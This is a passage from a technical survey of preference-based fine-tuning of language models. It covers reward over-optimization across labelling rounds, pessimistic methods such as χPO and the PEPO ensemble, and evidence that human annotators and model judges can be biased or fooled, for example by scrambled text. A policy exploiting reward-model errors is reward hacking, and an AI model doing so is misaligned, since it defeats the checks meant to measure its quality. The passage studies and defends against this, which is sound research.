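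Old labels stayed useful, since a reward model trained on all the labels so far gave better results than one trained on only the latest 1,000 or on 1,000 sampled from all rounds, even though each approach had used the same number of labels in total. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did no better than using the latest one. But with 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging came close to training on all the labels, as did a pessimistic rule that used the lowest of the models' scores.

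An over-optimized policy was harder to repair than the reward model. When each round continued from the previous policy instead of restarting, the average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy. A policy that has concentrated its probability on mistaken responses may no longer produce the responses needed for comparisons that would correct it.

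The policies explored only passively, so these results don't show whether deliberate exploration would expose the reward model's errors sooner. They also don't show whether unusual responses would mislead a labeller, because the labeller here was right by definition.

### Pessimism built into DPO

With a fixed dataset, the policy has to avoid errors that it can't correct. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak for this. If $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square reward error on the reference policy's responses, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average error on another policy's responses to

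$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}, \qquad C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Up to constants, $C^\pi$ is the $\chi^2$ divergence between the two policies. Suppose a policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives once in 1,000 samples. Then $C^\pi$ is 1,000, so the error can be 32 times as large as on reference responses, but the KL divergence is only 6.9.

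Their method, *$\chi^2$-preference optimization* ($\chi$PO), penalizes both divergences. It changes one line of DPO, replacing $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ with

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, this lowers the largest possible ratio of optimal to reference probability from about 22,000 to about 9.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a prompt where one common response has a known reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of one half. Two rare responses have rewards of 1 and 0, and all other responses have a reward of 0. No label involves either rare response, so the fitted reward is no better than a guess at which one is good. The table shows the results for $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference probability of 0.5% for each rare response.

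| Policy | Probability of the guessed response | Average reward if the guess is wrong | Average reward if it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| DPO | 60% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| $\chi$PO | 3% | 0.47 | 0.50 |

A wrong guess leaves the DPO policy worse than the reference policy. Yet if both cases are equally likely, DPO has a slightly higher expected reward, 0.50 against 0.48. Pessimism limits the damage from a wrong guess but doesn't raise the expected reward. In an online loop, DPO's policy would also soon produce the comparison that shows which case holds.

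The experimental results are consistent with this. Huang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows win rates against a baseline, with standard errors over three seeds.

| KL weight | Passes through the data | $\chi$PO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
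| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

The methods perform about equally at the standard setting in the first row. $\chi$PO is much safer when training runs too long or the KL weight is too small, partly because a given KL weight keeps its policy closer to the reference.

Huang and colleagues prove that offline VPO, which reverses the bonus, can fail unless the policy class is convex, an unrealistic condition for language models. XPO, which uses the opposite sign, does not need this condition. They also show that pessimism has limits when preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. On some problems, no algorithm can bring the expected duality gap below 1/8, however large the fixed dataset, even if the reference policy covers an equilibrium policy well.

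$\chi$PO's guarantee assumes that the labelled responses came from the reference policy. After exploration they come from many policies, and public datasets often contain responses from other companies' models. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, remove this assumption with an ensemble method called PEPO:

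1. Split the comparisons into $L$ parts and train a policy on each, with a slightly more conservative version of the DPO loss.
2. Score each response by the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it, after adjusting for differences in their overall level.
3. Rescale the scores so that they sum to one.

Suppose three policies give an unusual answer probabilities of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.02, and a familiar answer the rest. Without the adjustment, the lowest values for the two answers are 0.02 and 0.40, so after normalization the combined policy gives the unusual answer 5% of the time. A plain average would give it 37% of the time. To sample from the combined policy, PEPO draws a response from one member and accepts it with probability equal to the response's score divided by the probability that member gives it. Here it accepts 42% of draws, and greater disagreement would lower that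 share.

The proof covers only finite tables of prompts and responses, and the required data grow with the square of the number of possible responses. It also requires many policies, with the formula giving 19 for a single prompt with three responses and a 5% chance of failure. In practice, two or three policies worked best on the smaller models, because each extra policy leaves less data for the others. The main experiments apply the rule token by token, which is faster than the exact method but slightly less accurate.

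Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with responses from many models. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose at first and then dropped, while PEPO's levelled off. At each method's best epoch on a Llama model, PEPO won 76% of comparisons, $\chi$PO won 71%, and DPO with the supervised term won 70%. On a Mistral model, the figures were 87%, 83% and 72%.

### How reliable the labels are

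Pessimistic methods still rely on the labels they have, and there is little direct evidence on how labellers handle unusual responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. Two independent judgements would agree at that rate if one response had an 80% chance of winning each time. Consistency was low where people had first called a response only "slightly better", and the Bradley-Terry model predicts this kind of noise for close calls. But a repeat test can't detect a stable bias, because a person who makes the same mistake twice counts as consistent.

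One such bias favours familiar text. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Zhang et al. (2025, a different group from SELM's) found that annotators tend to prefer responses that a base model considers more likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove this bias, and even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it. Good unusual answers would then lose comparisons they should win, and exploration would seem less useful than it is.

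Annotators can also prefer a response that contains odd text. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) describes an annotator choosing the more helpful of two answers about flavourings for beef patties. One answer suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The annotator preferred the other, which included a remark about mayonnaise being used as a weapon, and gaze data showed that the annotator's attention was concentrated on that phrase. A single case can't show that the phrase caused the choice.

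Model judges can fail more severely. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested 7-billion-parameter language models on pairs of very short stories. When asked which text was better, every model preferred a story to the same words in random order at least 88% of the time. When asked which was more creative, all five fine-tuned models failed this test, and one chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Even when asked which was better, the models preferred a story that fitted the prompt to one written for a different prompt only 50–70% of the time. A policy that drifted into fluent but irrelevant answers could therefore earn good labels from such a judge. Dedicated reward models, which most exploration experiments use, may be more reliable.

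A labeller who often rejects unusual text may be right to do so. Nik Khah and Bahreini made stories less predictable by raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3, then read four pairs without knowing which story was which. They preferred the ordinary story every time. Across eight pairs, including four chosen by a different method, three of the less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable ones. The sample is tiny, so this evidence is only suggestive.

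Length is harder to correct for because its effect varies. When models judged which story was better, fine-tuning strengthened one model family's preference for longer stories and the other's for shorter ones. None of these studies tests answers beyond the labeller's expertise, where a confident mistake may be hardest to catch.

### Exploring while labelling, caution in use

A policy can explore while it collects labels and still be cautious with users. In a simple version of this by Asghari and colleagues, the policy samples from the five most probable tokens while collecting labels, but always takes the most probable one in evaluation. This makes the final output more predictable, but it isn't pessimism, because the reward model may overestimate the reward for that output.

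A fuller separation would train two policies on the same labels, an optimistic one to write responses for the labeller and a pessimistic one for users. PEPO could provide the pessimistic policy. Its output comes from several policies and can't be saved as a single model, so Barla and colleagues consider it suitable only as the last step of training. They leave optimistic ensemble versions of online DPO to future work, and neither they nor Asghari and colleagues tested the optimistic and pessimistic policies together.

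The separation requires more computation: a second round of training and, with PEPO, several models to generate each answer. It also uses labels on responses that the cautious policy may never produce, even though Tang and colleagues found that a policy learns most from responses close to its own. If the labellers are users of a live product, they still see the exploratory responses.

A cautious policy also takes longer to benefit from a discovery. In the example with the familiar and unusual answers, suppose the cautious and optimistic policies both use a margin of two standard errors. The cautious policy needs about 180 labels to adopt the unusual answer if it is better, unless labels on similar answers help. The optimistic policy drops the unusual answer after about 37 labels if it is worse.

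If the labeller overrates the unusual answer, the cautious policy adopts it after the same 180 labels. The experiments by Wolf and colleagues and by Asghari and colleagues can't measure this harm, because the same model labels the responses and scores the finished policy. Detecting such errors would require a second source of judgement, such as a domain expert or a program that can verify the answer, to check the unusual responses that win.
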